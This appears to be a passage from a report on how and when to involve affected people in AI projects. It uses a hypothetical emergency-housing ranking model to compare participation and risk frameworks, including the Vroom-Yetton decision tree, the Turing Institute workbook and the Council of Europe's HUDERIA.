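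Applicants invited to take part in the housing project would have much more influence in its first month than a year after launch, but far less information. In the first month, the department could drop the model with one email. However, applicants have nothing to look at yet, and nobody knows that the model will rank people low if they have been sleeping on friends' sofas and don't appear in the records. A year after launch, that pattern is easy to see, but by then the department has signed a contract and moved the staff who used to read applications, and the shelters have planned around the ranking.

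The dilemma is a little less severe for software. Jauhar and colleagues describe how developers build in tools for monitoring a model after release so that they can retrain, replace or withdraw it. The model may therefore be easier to change than the jobs and contracts that have come to depend on it. Late objections can also create problems for the deciding body. When Delhi's government decided on its own to install surveillance systems in classrooms, teachers and parents resisted, and the dispute went to the High Court.

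Jauhar and colleagues time participation using an hourglass model from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how countries write constitutions. Elster wanted wide participation at the start and the end, with a closed assembly bargaining in between. For AI, this means non-experts help frame the problem and later respond to the system in use, while engineers do most of the building. The reason is that teaching non-experts enough to comment on the technical work takes time and money that a small agency may not have.

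Some commenters on a draft of the study objected that anyone might have something useful to say at any stage. Jauhar and colleagues reply that the hourglass is guidance and that teams may depart from it. They also make an important exception for the stage when engineers turn raw records into the *features* that a model uses, such as "number of previous addresses". Many biases can enter at this stage, they say, and an urgent warning from a non-expert should override the general plan. This exception weakens the case for closing the middle stages to non-experts. A housing applicant does not need to understand the mathematics to explain that many previous addresses can be a sign that someone has fled violence.

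### What is still open at each stage

The table follows the housing model through the six stages of development.

| Stage | What people can still change | What is largely fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether to rank applicants by computer at all, or to fix something else first | The law and most of the budget |
| Collecting and labelling data | What the form asks, which old records to leave out, who judges the example cases | That there will be a model, and its purpose |
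| Setting objectives | Which mistakes are worst, and how much accuracy to give up for a ranking that caseworkers can explain | The facts available; the model cannot give priority to something nobody recorded |
| Testing | Which cases to try, and whether the results are good enough | The design, unless the team goes back a stage |
| Release | Whether to launch, for whom, and with what right of appeal | Most of the spending and the model's basic behaviour |
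| Monitoring | Corrections, retraining or withdrawal | Places already given or refused, and the routines of staff |

The right-hand column grows longer as the project goes on, so a department that first invites people at the testing stage has already made most of the decisions. Monitoring still matters, but only if complaints reach someone who can act. In 2022 India tested DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition to check air passengers, at three airports. Passengers complained on social media about technical faults, but Jauhar and colleagues could find little or no public information on whether the complaints led to any improvement.

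In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through a similar sequence and ask what form a collective decision could take at each point. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Their proposal for the start of a project bears on Collingridge's dilemma. People who cannot yet know how a system will behave can still agree on binding conditions it must meet before anyone may use it. For example, they might accept software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough.

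The voters first choose a few measures, using a voting method that picks several winners and represents different groups fairly. They then set a threshold for each measure, for which Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median, the middle value. Suppose five groups each set a limit on the share of urgent housing cases that the model may wrongly rank low, and their limits are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 20 per cent. The average is 7.2 and the median is 5. If the last group exaggerates and says 90, the average rises to 21.2 but the median is still 5, so exaggerating gains the group nothing. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measures and thresholds together, which they regard as an open problem.

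At the data stage, people may well have opinions about the mix of data, though few have opinions about individual records. Voters could say what share should come from case files, shelter logs or hospital referrals, and a formula would combine their answers into a single set of proportions. They could also veto a whole type of data, such as police records. At the labelling stage, the people who label examples often disagree. If three out of five caseworkers call a case urgent, a majority rule labels it urgent and discards the other two opinions. A *soft label* would keep the disagreement by recording the case as 60 per cent urgent, which makes sense where urgency is partly a matter of judgement.

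The public can take part even in choosing a model's design, which affects how much energy the system uses and whether anyone can explain its results. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that developers can easily dismiss public opinion at this stage by appealing to technical constraints. One of their answers is to have experts list workable designs and let the public choose among them. Another is to let the public veto designs it finds unacceptable, without giving it full control over the final choice. Both leave experts a lot of influence, because whoever decides which designs are workable can exclude the ones they dislike.

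This paper is theoretical and does not test the methods on real participants. Running all of them on one housing model would also take a lot of effort from people who have little spare time. Bachmann and colleagues accept that most people would need a chance to learn and deliberate before voting, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them on the more technical questions. Representatives would then take part instead of the affected people themselves, as in the court example.

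### Models with no particular purpose

Everything so far assumes that someone can say what the system is for. With a general-purpose model the uses are open-ended, which makes it hard to list the people it affects or to ask them a sensible question. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model that is meant for almost everything. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.)

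They used the four questions from Delgado and colleagues to rate the ways developers were already taking outside input. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. They rated it as consultation on every question because the people choosing, usually crowd-workers or contractors, apply the developer's own standards. Projects that invited the public to help write rules for a model rated somewhat higher on who took part and why. But participants had no guarantee that their input would affect the model, and no say in whether the company developed it, what other data was used, or where it was deployed. *Red teaming*, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, fell between consultation and inclusion, and the developer again decided what to do with the findings.

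Suresh and colleagues attribute the ceiling to two causes. First, the few companies that control the models have little reason to share control, because they answer to their shareholders and tend to say that they are not liable for what others do with their products. Second, people know most about their own surroundings, and questions about a universal model are removed from those surroundings. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether a language model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions. This second cause would remain even if a government or an open-source community built the model.

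The proposed remedy is to add places where people can take part, using terms borrowed from the layers of a floor. The *foundation* is the general model. The *subfloor* sits on top of it and is shared across one field, such as health care or journalism. It might include adapted models, data, audits and rules, and non-profits, local governments, unions or community groups would own it. The *surface* is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people affected can decide whether to have the tool at all.

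Suresh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a clinic wants software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The software must handle many accents and dialects without making medical errors or repeating stereotypes. The developer of the general model is too far away to know the risks in detail, and a single clinic has too little data to check for them. So patient groups pool their efforts at the subfloor. One group, in a mostly Black community, collects recordings of African American speech and asks Black midwives which harms to test for. An Asian-American group does the same for its community's accents and flags mental health as a risk. Together they adapt a shared speech model and design continuing audits for it. Each clinic's patients and staff then start from those results when deciding whether they want the software and on what terms patients can opt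 out.

The subfloor can also give people bargaining power over the company that develops the underlying model. An individual journalist can do little about a developer that trains a model on her articles without paying. In another example, news organisations and writers act together, perhaps through the NewsGuild, a media workers' union, to assert their copyright and negotiate a licence. A similar project, UbuntuAI, proposes a dataset of African artists' work that developers would have to license, with payment to the artists. The project was still exploratory when Suresh and colleagues wrote about it.

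The layers suit the housing case. Several cities and homelessness charities could build a subfloor with shared test cases, including people who move often or have no documents, and each city's applicants could then concentrate on local priorities. This depends on someone paying for the subfloor and on the company that provides the foundation responding to requests from it. Suresh and colleagues say that the foundation should remain open to demands from the other layers, but the structure doesn't oblige a company to respond. An adapted model also inherits faults from the general one, and the groups working in the other layers may be unable to remove them.

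The persuasion case fits less well. If a clinic offers the assistant to people who want to stop smoking, health charities and former smokers could decide how far it may use the fear of death to persuade them. But a user who wants help wearing down a relative asks in the company's own app. No hospital, union or charity is involved, so only the company's general rules apply. As long as people use these models directly, some participation has to happen at the foundation, under the ceiling.

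Bachmann and colleagues would require a separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose model. This gives people a concrete question to answer, but a widely used model would need an enormous number of authorisations. Their method for checking the finished system could be more practical for such models. They treat the system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of various groups and produces an answer. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on university courses, and education authorities, parents' associations and eight universities have each said what they want from it.

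Social choice theory has standard tests for such functions. One, called *participation*, requires that stating its preferences never gets a group an answer it considers worse. A system could fail this test if it used what people revealed about themselves to serve its owner's aims. Since AI systems are too unpredictable for a guarantee, Bachmann and colleagues propose running many requests with and without each group's input and counting the failures. Another test is for unfairness over time, such as a university never appearing in the answers although it offers suitable courses. The persuasion company could use such tests to check whether a panel's preferences had changed the assistant's behaviour as the panel wanted, but it would first need benchmarks, which do not exist yet.

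None of these tests determines which groups' preferences the company should use. Treating every group alike is a standard requirement for elections, but Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it is right for AI, because a system affects some people far more than others. They leave open who the stakeholders are, and suggest that each group's weight should be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. Someone would then have to choose the council, and Lagerspetz notes that the all-affected principle was supposed to prevent this sort of regress.

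## Choosing a level by the need for quality and for public acceptance

Once the housing department knows whom to invite, it must decide how much influence to give them. Managers face a similar choice with their own staff, and in 1973 the psychologist Victor Vroom and his colleague Philip Yetton published a rule for making it. *Leadership and Decision-Making* (Vroom and Yetton, 1976) presents the rule as a decision tree. The manager answers a series of questions about the problem, and the answers lead to a method that ranges from deciding alone to deciding with the whole group.

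In this model, a decision has to be good and people have to accept it. The public should be less involved when technical quality matters, since people without the relevant training may choose badly, and more involved when acceptance matters, since people tend to resist decisions made for them. When the city chooses how to encrypt applicants' records, quality matters a great deal and hardly anyone will object to the method, so the technical staff can decide alone. On a hospital ward, almost any rota for weekend shifts will do if the nurses accept it, so they may as well draw it up together.

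### A rule for managers, adapted for public agencies

Hill (1977), in *A Test of the Validity of the Vroom-Yetton Model of Leadership Decision-Making*, traces the model to a review of research on involving workers in decisions, which Vroom finished in 1968. Some field experiments had shown that participation raised productivity, while other studies had found no difference. Vroom then set out with Yetton, a graduate student at the time, to determine how much participation different situations call for.

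The criteria in their model are the quality of the decision, whether staff accept it, and the time taken to reach it. The model's rules eliminate unsuitable ways of deciding. For instance, a manager who lacks the information for a good decision must ask others before deciding. If the decision will fail unless staff accept it, and they might not, she must at least ask for their ideas. When several options remain, she chooses the one that uses the least staff time, so staff are involved only as much as a good and workable decision requires.

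Under the rules, the need for quality is a reason to involve people when the manager knows too little. It is a reason to keep them out of the final decision only when they do not share the organisation's goals, because they might then agree on something that suits them but harms the organisation.

In 1990 John Clayton Thomas, a scholar of public administration, adapted the model for government agencies. *Decision-Making and Ecosystem-Based Management* (Daniels, Lawrence and Alig, 1996) describes his version, which keeps the five outcomes but changes what some of them commit the deciding body to.

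| Outcome | Manager and staff | Agency and public |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous decision | The manager decides with the information to hand | The agency decides alone |
| Modified autonomous decision | The manager gets facts from staff, perhaps without telling them what the problem is, then decides | The agency seeks input, then makes a decision that may or may not reflect it |
| Segmented consultation | The manager asks staff for ideas one by one, then makes a decision that may or may not reflect them | The agency asks separate groups for ideas, then makes a decision that reflects their influence |
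| Unitary consultation | The same, in one meeting | The same, with the public as a single assembled group |
| Joint or public decision | The group looks for a consensus, and the manager carries out whatever it supports | The agency and the assembled public try to agree on a solution |

Thomas gave the public more influence in consultation, and less in a joint decision, than the original model gives staff. A manager who consults staff may ignore what they say, whereas an agency that consults the public should let the public's ideas influence the result. In a joint decision, the manager in the original model commits herself to any solution the group supports, but Thomas's agency has to agree to the solution too. His public decision is therefore close to Arnstein's partnership, and it provides a level that the IAP2 spectrum lacks, between giving advice and having the final say. Neither version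 includes a level at which the group or the public decides alone.

### The housing case on two routes

The agency reaches one of these outcomes by answering seven yes-or-no questions in order. The questions are below, with the answers the housing department would probably give.

| Question | Housing department's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Do professional standards, laws or technical limits make some solutions better than others? | Yes. The law protects certain priority claims, and some rankings predict harm better than others. |
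| 2. Does the agency already have enough information to make a good decision? | No. Its records are patchy and contain little about people who gave up. |
| 3. Is the choice so limited that alternative solutions are unlikely to be acceptable? | No if the department is still designing the model. Largely yes if it has already bought one. |
| 4. Does carrying out the decision depend on public acceptance? | Yes. Caseworkers and shelters can work around the ranking, and the council can cancel it. |
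| 5. If so, is the public reasonably certain to accept a decision that the agency makes alone? | No. Residents already disagree about who should come first. |
| 6. Does the relevant public share the agency's goals? | Not as a whole. The department wants to prevent the most harm, while some residents want to reward waiting. |
| 7. Is the preferred solution likely to cause conflict within the public? | Yes. Families, people who have waited longest and people who are ill want the same places. |

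Daniels and colleagues gave the same seven answers for a very different problem, managing ecosystems in the United States that spread over both public and private land. In parts of the West, nineteenth-century land grants to railways had left a checkerboard of public and private squares, each a mile wide, so no single owner controlled enough land to manage a whole forest or river. Officials knew little about the private squares, and ranchers, loggers and environmentalists disagreed bitterly. Daniels and colleagues also answered the third question both ways, because some local decisions were open and others were not.

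If the alternatives are still open, these answers lead to a public decision. The agency needs people's acceptance, does not share all their goals and does not know enough to find a good solution alone. Daniels and colleagues therefore want the agency and the public to define the problem and collect facts together, then agree on a plan. In the housing case, the department would meet with applicants, caseworkers and other residents to decide what counts as urgent. They would compare the records with what shelter staff know, and the department would start using the ranking only after both sides had accepted it.

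This would be hard to organise. Daniels and colleagues mention a rule of thumb in dispute resolution that direct negotiation stops working with more than fifteen participants. Two thousand applicants would need representatives, and one for each side would not be enough. In the land disputes, both the environmentalists and the industries ranged from moderate to extreme, so a single delegate could not speak for either. The applicants are also divided, because they are competing for the same places.

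If the choice is largely fixed, the same answers lead to segmented consultation. Suppose the city has already signed a contract for a ready-made model whose inputs it cannot change. The department would then meet parents, single homeless people and caseworkers separately, ask each group where the ranking goes wrong, and adjust what it still can, such as the appeals procedure. Daniels and colleagues reason that bringing hostile groups together may only increase tension when they have little to bargain over. A public forum can also raise false hopes. For example, once the government lists a species as endangered, the law requires it to designate critical habitat, and a meeting about whether to do so would suggest that the government has a choice when it may not.

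The third question does not distinguish between a choice closed by someone else, as when Congress wrote the law on habitat, and one closed by the deciding body, as when the housing department signed its own contract. If the department buys the model before answering the questions, the tree requires less public participation than if it had waited. An agency could therefore avoid the public by buying early and still follow the tree correctly.

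The department can prevent this by going through the questions before it buys anything, while it is still deciding whether to have a model at all. It can then go through them again for each smaller decision after the purchase, since even a ready-made model usually leaves some things open, such as how far caseworkers may overrule it.

### Where the two versions disagree

The original rules, which Hill lists in full, give a different result for the housing case. Under the *goal congruence rule*, a manager should not share the final decision when quality matters and the staff do not share the organisation's goals, which removes the joint decision. Under the *conflict rule*, a manager who needs acceptance but cannot count on it should not consult people one by one if they are likely to disagree, because they need a chance to resolve their differences with full knowledge of the problem. This removes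 separate consultation. Other rules remove the two options in which the manager decides without asking for ideas. That leaves only consulting everyone in one meeting and then deciding, whether or not the alternatives are open.

So the public version leads to a joint decision where the original forbids one, and keeps rival groups apart where the original requires bringing them together. The first difference is easier to defend. A firm's staff work for the firm, so the manager can reasonably guard against a vote for easier work that would hurt the firm. A housing department works for the public, and its goals are part of what people disagree about, so it would be odd to exclude residents from the decision because they want something else from their city. The group could still agree on an unlawful ranking, but under Thomas's version the department can refuse to agree to it.

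The second difference is harder to judge. Separate meetings are calmer, and people sleeping outside may speak more freely without shelter managers in the room. But then only the department hears every group, and it can misreport to the parents what the single applicants wanted. Giving all the groups a written account of every meeting would reduce this risk without putting them in the same room.

Small changes in wording can also change the outcome. Almost everyone in the city agrees that emergency housing should go to the people who need it most. If the department describes its goal that way, the public shares the goal, and under the original rules that single change moves the housing case from group consultation to a joint decision. If the department describes its goal as preventing the most hospital admissions per housing place, many residents disagree, and the case returns to group consultation.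 The department writes the description, so it has a good deal of control over which level the rules recommend.

Thomas's version also dropped a useful eighth question from the original, whether subordinates have enough information to make a good decision, although the original's rules used the answer only for problems that affect one person. The remaining seven questions show that the department lacks information but not who has it. Applicants know things that a random sample of residents does not, yet the tree leads to the same outcome for both groups. The tree also gives one outcome for a whole decision, so the department cannot use it to assign the technical parts to experts and the rest to the public.

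### How well the advice works

Hill studied two organisations to see whether people who follow the model make better decisions. He described situations to people in leadership positions, asked how they would decide, and compared their answers with the model's and with measures of performance and satisfaction. Their answers generally resembled the model's, but the link between following it and doing well was weak, and Hill concluded that it did not strongly support the model as advice. The participants broke the goal congruence rule, which the public version of the model drops, about as often as they would have by choosing at random, although they broke every other rule less often than that. Pate and Heiman (1987), in *A Test of the Vroom‐Yetton Decision Model in Seven Field Settings*, warn that the model will give faulty prescriptions if it is wrong about the effects of leaders' behaviour.

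According to Daniels and colleagues, Thomas tested the model on 42 public decisions by government agencies. For each decision, he recorded the features of the situation and how the agency had decided, and rated the result as effective, mixed or uncertain, or ineffective. He then used the model to work out the recommended level of public involvement. The further an agency had departed from that level, the less effective its decision tended to be. Most departures were towards too little involvement.

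This result is encouraging, but it supports the model less than it seems to, because the agencies mostly erred by involving the public too little. It therefore also fits the much simpler advice to involve the public more. To separate the two, Thomas would have needed many cases in which an agency involved people more than the model called for. Hindsight may also be a problem, because anyone who knows that angry residents blocked a project will find it hard to record that the residents' acceptance did not matter.

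A larger test applied a later, equation-based version of the model, developed by Vroom and Arthur Jago, to 241 published cases of environmental decision-making. This version recommended nearly the same level of participation almost every time, which is a serious fault in a tool for choosing between levels. The researchers had to adjust its main equations to make meaningful recommendations more likely. In most cases, officials had chosen a level close to the recommended one, probably without having heard of the model. Decisions that matched the recommendation generally won more acceptance from stakeholders and set better environmental standards. That agrees with Thomas's result, although the agencies he studied more often fell short of the recommended level.

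A study of 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies bears on the model's central assumption, although it did not test the model itself. The researchers measured how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how much participants could shape the decision, and how well stakeholder groups were represented, then assessed the strength of the environmental provisions in the resulting plans, agreements and permits. All three features made a difference, even after allowing for what the lead agency had wanted. Participants' power to shape the decision was the most stable predictor of strong provisions. More intensive communication was associated with stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health.

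These results generally held across a wide range of circumstances. If sharing power helps almost everywhere, an agency has less reason to work through seven questions before deciding whether to share it. But nobody assigned the levels of participation at random. Agencies may have shared power mostly where they could see it would work, as the model recommends and as most officials in the 241 cases seem to have done. The same pattern would then appear even if sharing power did harm elsewhere. *Pathways to Implementation*, an analysis of 307 published cases, also found that participation was associated with stronger environmental provisions, especially where communication was intense and participants had power to decide. It probably draws on many of the same cases, so it is weak independent confirmation.

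How an agency runs a process matters as well as the level of participation it chooses. Wastchak (2013), in *Public Participation and the Impact of Third-Party Facilitators*, reanalysed 239 environmental cases from studies published between 1970 and 2000. Processes with a facilitator, someone whose job is to run the discussion, succeeded more often than those without one, and they did best when the facilitator came from outside the agency. An agency that pays for an outsider may also take the process more seriously in other ways, so the facilitator may not explain all of the difference. None of the seven questions covers how a process is run, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives little guidance on carrying out the strategy it selects. The housing department could choose the right level and still fail because its own project manager chaired every meeting.

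The environmental evidence all comes from published case studies, and researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic success or failure than a routine permit. The outcomes are also a poor guide to a housing model. In the 305 cases, participants' views on the environment strongly predicted the result, which is unsurprising because environmentalists with power will probably write stronger environmental rules. If the housing department gave parents more power, it would probably get a ranking that was better for parents, but no outside standard could show whether it was better overall.

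No comparable test on AI projects seems to exist. Such projects would also fit poorly with the model's assumption that one decision-maker controls the outcome. Daniels and colleagues admit that this assumption is false for a forest with many owners. They still defend the model because public land managers have their own legal powers and must account for how they involve the public. The housing department is accountable in the same way. But if its vendor built the ranking on another company's general-purpose AI model, three organisations each determined part of the result, and each can truthfully tell applicants that it did not make some of the choices.

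### People who cannot obstruct a decision

In the persuasion case, the choice of level depends almost entirely on whether the company's rules depend on public acceptance. No professional standard sets how much persuasion is too much, so the need for technical quality is fairly low. The assistant will follow the rules whatever the public thinks of them. Users who dislike the rules can leave, and if few do, the company can reasonably answer that the rules do not depend on public acceptance. Under the original rules for choosing a level, every option then remains open, and the company should take the quickest, which is to decide alone.

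Suppose that campaigners organise a boycott large enough to force the company to withdraw its rules. Public acceptance is now essential, and the company cannot count on it. When acceptance matters and technical quality does not, the original model has a *fairness rule* that allows only a joint decision. The public therefore moves from the lowest level of participation to the highest because it can now force the company to withdraw its rules, although the assistant's behaviour and its effect on the relative whom a user wears down have not changed.

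Daniels and colleagues consider acceptance crucial in land management because the groups involved can appeal, sue, lobby for new laws, go to the press or sabotage the work. Applicants for emergency housing can do very little of this. The people who can obstruct the ranking are the caseworkers, the shelters and the council, so the department could get all the acceptance it needs, in the model's sense, without meeting an applicant. It would have to talk to applicants only if it counted them as a source of information.

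The problem is smaller in a firm, because the staff who carry out a decision often have to live with it. AI systems often separate the people who carry out a decision from the people who live with it. The department could decide that it needs applicants' acceptance even though they cannot stop the ranking, but its reason would have to come from outside the model, such as the view that people have equal standing in decisions about their lives. The model also counts only the manager's and staff's time, so it leaves out the effect of a month's delay on people waiting for a bed. None of the seven questions covers how badly a mistake could hurt someone, though an applicant wrongly ranked last may spend the winter outside.

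## Matching participation to risk

Risk-based frameworks start from potential harm, which Vroom and Yetton's questions leave out. The more a system could hurt people, the more those people should take part in decisions about it. European public bodies can draw on two closely related frameworks of this kind. The Alan Turing Institute wrote one for British civil servants. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, approved the other in 2025 and 2026, after asking the Institute for a first proposal.

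### From a list of people to an objective

*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Institute, sets out a three-step Stakeholder Engagement Process. The team begins by describing the planned system, the setting in which people will use it and the data behind it. It lists the groups the system may affect, notes anything that makes them vulnerable, such as age or disability, and sketches how the system could help or harm them. It then judges which groups matter most, much as in the stakeholder rankings described earlier. The team first does all this internally, using planning documents and desk research.

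The team then does a *positionality reflection*, in which members consider how their own backgrounds affect what they notice. They discuss their age, ethnicity, schooling and family income, and who in the team can object to a plan. They compare the answers with the list of affected groups and note which viewpoints are missing. Hiring people with the missing experience may not be enough. Leslie and colleagues warn that a team is unlikely to make real use of their knowledge if they all hold junior posts and cannot make decisions.

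Finally, the team sets an objective for engaging stakeholders and picks a method to match. The objective depends on the risk of harm, since involvement should be proportionate to it, and on the gap between what team members know from experience and what the affected people know. The team chooses from four objectives, which the workbook applies to the *impact assessment*, a review of the project's likely harms and benefits.

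| Objective | What stakeholders can do | What happens in the impact assessment | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | The team publishes it | Newsletters, letters, talks by experts |
| Consult | Give views on topics the team has chosen | The team invites comments and considers them for later assessments | Surveys, interviews |
| Partner | Help to set the agenda and make decisions | Both sides decide whether the project is justifiable | Focus groups, citizens' panels |
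| Empower | Gather evidence and decide for themselves | Stakeholders run their own assessment and decide whether the project is justifiable | Citizens' juries and assemblies |

The method alone does not show which objective a team has chosen. The workbook lists interviews under both "consult" and "partner", and citizens' juries under every objective except "consult".

Its main example is a local authority that wants an AI system to plan public transport routes and timetables. The authority expects that neglecting the risks would harm the community, rates the project as medium to high risk, and decides that "partner" and "empower" fit best. It partners with residents by holding varied and representative focus groups, whose members describe how they get around the city and help decide which possible impacts deserve the most attention. It empowers residents by recruiting a citizens' jury, which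 gathers evidence, deliberates and drafts a roadmap for designing and developing the system.

Both labels overstate the public's influence. The focus groups help choose topics, which falls well short of partnership on Arnstein's ladder. The jury's roadmap is only advice unless the authority has promised to follow it, and the example includes no such promise. The jury also seems to assume that the authority will build the system.

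In the housing case, both factors favour a high objective. A wrong ranking could lead to someone's death, and the officials probably all have secure homes. The department could therefore partner with applicants, who would help to choose which harms the assessment covers and share the decision on whether the ranking is justifiable. But the usual methods would miss many applicants. Online surveys don't reach people without internet access, door-to-door interviewers don't meet people who sleep outside, and a jury of 12 to 24 people who mirror the city might not include an applicant. Small focus groups in shelters and advice centres, with payment, transport and childcare, would work better, and the workbook suggests all of these.

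Leslie and colleagues give no formula for combining the two factors. They also accept that a short deadline or a small budget may conflict with the objective the factors suggest. The team then has to strike a balance and record its reasons, so a department that wanted to partner with applicants could survey them instead and still follow the process.

### Turning risk into a number

The Institute's earlier proposal to the Council of Europe left less to the team's judgement. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, score each possible harm by adding three numbers:

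risk score = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

- *Gravity* is 1 for minor harm, 2 for serious but temporary harm, 3 for significant and lasting harm, and 4 for catastrophic harm such as death or irreversible injury. The team assumes the worst case.
- *Number of people affected* is 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that.
- *Likelihood* runs from 1 (unlikely) through 2 (possible) and 3 (likely) to 4 (very likely).

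Scores range from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less is low, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The harm with the highest score determines the advice for the whole project. If that score is 6.5 or higher, the proposal recommends comprehensive engagement throughout the project, such as partnering with people or empowering them. If it is lower, the proposal recommends "appropriate" engagement and leaves the team to set the objective.

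Risk analysts often multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add them instead because they treat the scales as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by about the same amount. They also add the number of people affected, with half the weight of severity or likelihood. A tenfold rise in that number adds 0.5 to the score, so a hundredfold rise adds as much as moving from "unlikely" to "possible". This protects small groups, because a grave harm to a few hundred people can still produce a high score.

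The table applies the formula to the two invented cases, assuming that the housing model affects no more than 10,000 people while it is in use.

| Possible harm, as the team judges it | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant wrongly ranked last dies outdoors; possible | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 | High |
| The same harm; unlikely | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |
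| An applicant suffers lasting damage to health; possible | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| An applicant has a few very bad weeks; possible | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | Low |
| The assistant pressures people in small ways; very likely | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |

Gravity is based on the worst case, so the housing department should use one of the first two rows. Under the proposal, whether it should then partner with applicants depends on whether officials call a death "possible" or "unlikely", words the proposal defines only loosely. Counting applicants over more years would add 0.5 to each housing score but wouldn't change any levels. The proposal also misapplies its own scale. It describes a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as high risk, but the score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

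The score gives the company a reason to involve people in the persuasion case simply because the company may harm them, whereas Vroom and Yetton's rules let it decide alone because the public could not obstruct it. The score also counts the relative whom a user wears down as much as the user. The proposal further recommends an oversight board representing the affected communities if a system could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer and poses risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An assistant that argues about politics with millions of people could well meet those conditions.

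### What the Council of Europe approved

The version that the Council of Europe eventually approved has no such formula. It is called HUDERIA, and it is a method for working out how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general method on 26 February 2025 and a first set of supporting materials, on risk analysis, on 25 February 2026. HUDERIA has no legal force, so governments and companies may use all, part or none of it.

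HUDERIA has four parts: a risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, a fuller impact assessment and a plan for reducing harm. The risk analysis rates each possible harm on four variables, which the housing case can illustrate:

- *Scale* is how serious the harm is. For an applicant wrongly ranked last, it could be illness, assault or death.
- *Scope* covers how many people the harm affects, how vulnerable they are and for how long it lasts. Applicants are few compared with the city's population, but nearly all of them are vulnerable.
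- *Reversibility* is how far anyone can restore people to their earlier situation. The department can offer a place a week late, but it cannot undo frostbite.
- *Probability* is how likely the harm is. Before the department has built and tested the model, it can only estimate this.

The next step is *triage*, which determines whether a system needs the full procedure. The team can stop if the analysis finds that the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or that the effects would be insignificant. It can also stop if it rejects the system as incompatible with human rights. If the analysis finds serious possible impacts, the team may need to do more, including engaging stakeholders. The housing model would go on to the later stages. The Council of Europe lists housing among the areas of potential concern, and elsewhere uses a model that allocates public benefits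 to show how a poor group can be highly exposed to a system's faults.

The level of participation "should be informed by" these risks, but no rule specifies which level a given risk requires. Engagement is optional, and the team or the responsible authority makes the final decision on how to do it. The most specific advice is to consider including people who are disproportionately at risk, especially vulnerable, or poorly placed to influence the system. Housing applicants are all three, so the department has a strong reason to involve them, but it could do so through either twenty interviews or a shared decision.

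More detailed resources were supposed to help with this choice, with questions for identifying the most relevant stakeholders, a description of the factors that determine objectives and levels of engagement, and examples of methods. The April 2026 edition still listed them as due to be developed and adopted that year. A copy of the Council of Europe's online summary, *HUDERIA*, saved in June 2026, listed only the general method and the risk-analysis materials as approved. So by mid-2026, users had official help with rating a risk but not with deciding how much participation that rating warranted.

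During triage, the team asks whether it should build the system at all and whether existing methods would solve the problem better. It normally consults stakeholders afterwards, so applicants who think the department should hire more caseworkers instead of buying a model would be heard after officials had made at least a first decision against them. The Council of Europe lets users change the order, and it suggests returning to the question of whether to build the system once the team has a plan for reducing harm. A department that wanted applicants' views on that question could ask for them first.

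### Rating a risk before hearing from the people at risk

The main weakness of these frameworks is that their reasoning is circular. The team rates the risk to decide how much to involve affected people, but it often needs to hear from those people to know what the risk is.

Suppose the housing department tests its model on past applications and finds that it rarely ranks an urgent case low. Officials conclude that serious harm is unlikely and run only a short online survey. But people who gave up before applying or slept on friends' sofas are missing from the old records, so the test could not have revealed harm to them. Applicants would have pointed this out in a proper discussion, but the department didn't hold one because it had rated the risk too low.

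A team that is short of time may leave people out of the risk rating altogether. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a pilot of HUDERIA's risk analysis on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. With little time and few experts available, the team had an AI system generate sample answers to the risk questions. It used them only for a first overview of possible problems, alongside a separate process in which people deliberated about the tool's ethics. The team concluded that a balanced assessment would need considerable further human input, but a busier team might rely on the generated answers alone.

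Frameworks usually treat the first risk rating as provisional. In the Turing process, the team reconsiders its list of stakeholders, its own standpoint and its objective every time it repeats the impact assessment. HUDERIA also includes regular reviews. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) proposes that organisations track errors and complaints while a system is in use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, its provider or its setting. It also proposes giving affected communities enough information to check whether the safeguards work.

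Repeating the assessment helps only if the team learns something new between rounds. If the same officials look at the same records, they will probably reach the same rating. Complaints can bring in new information, but people who don't know that a model ranked them are unlikely to complain about it, and by the time anyone does, the department has already given the places to others. HUDERIA leaves the plan for monitoring a system to the last of its four parts, which a team can skip if it has rated the system as harmless. Systems whose risks the team missed may therefore be the least likely to be reassessed.

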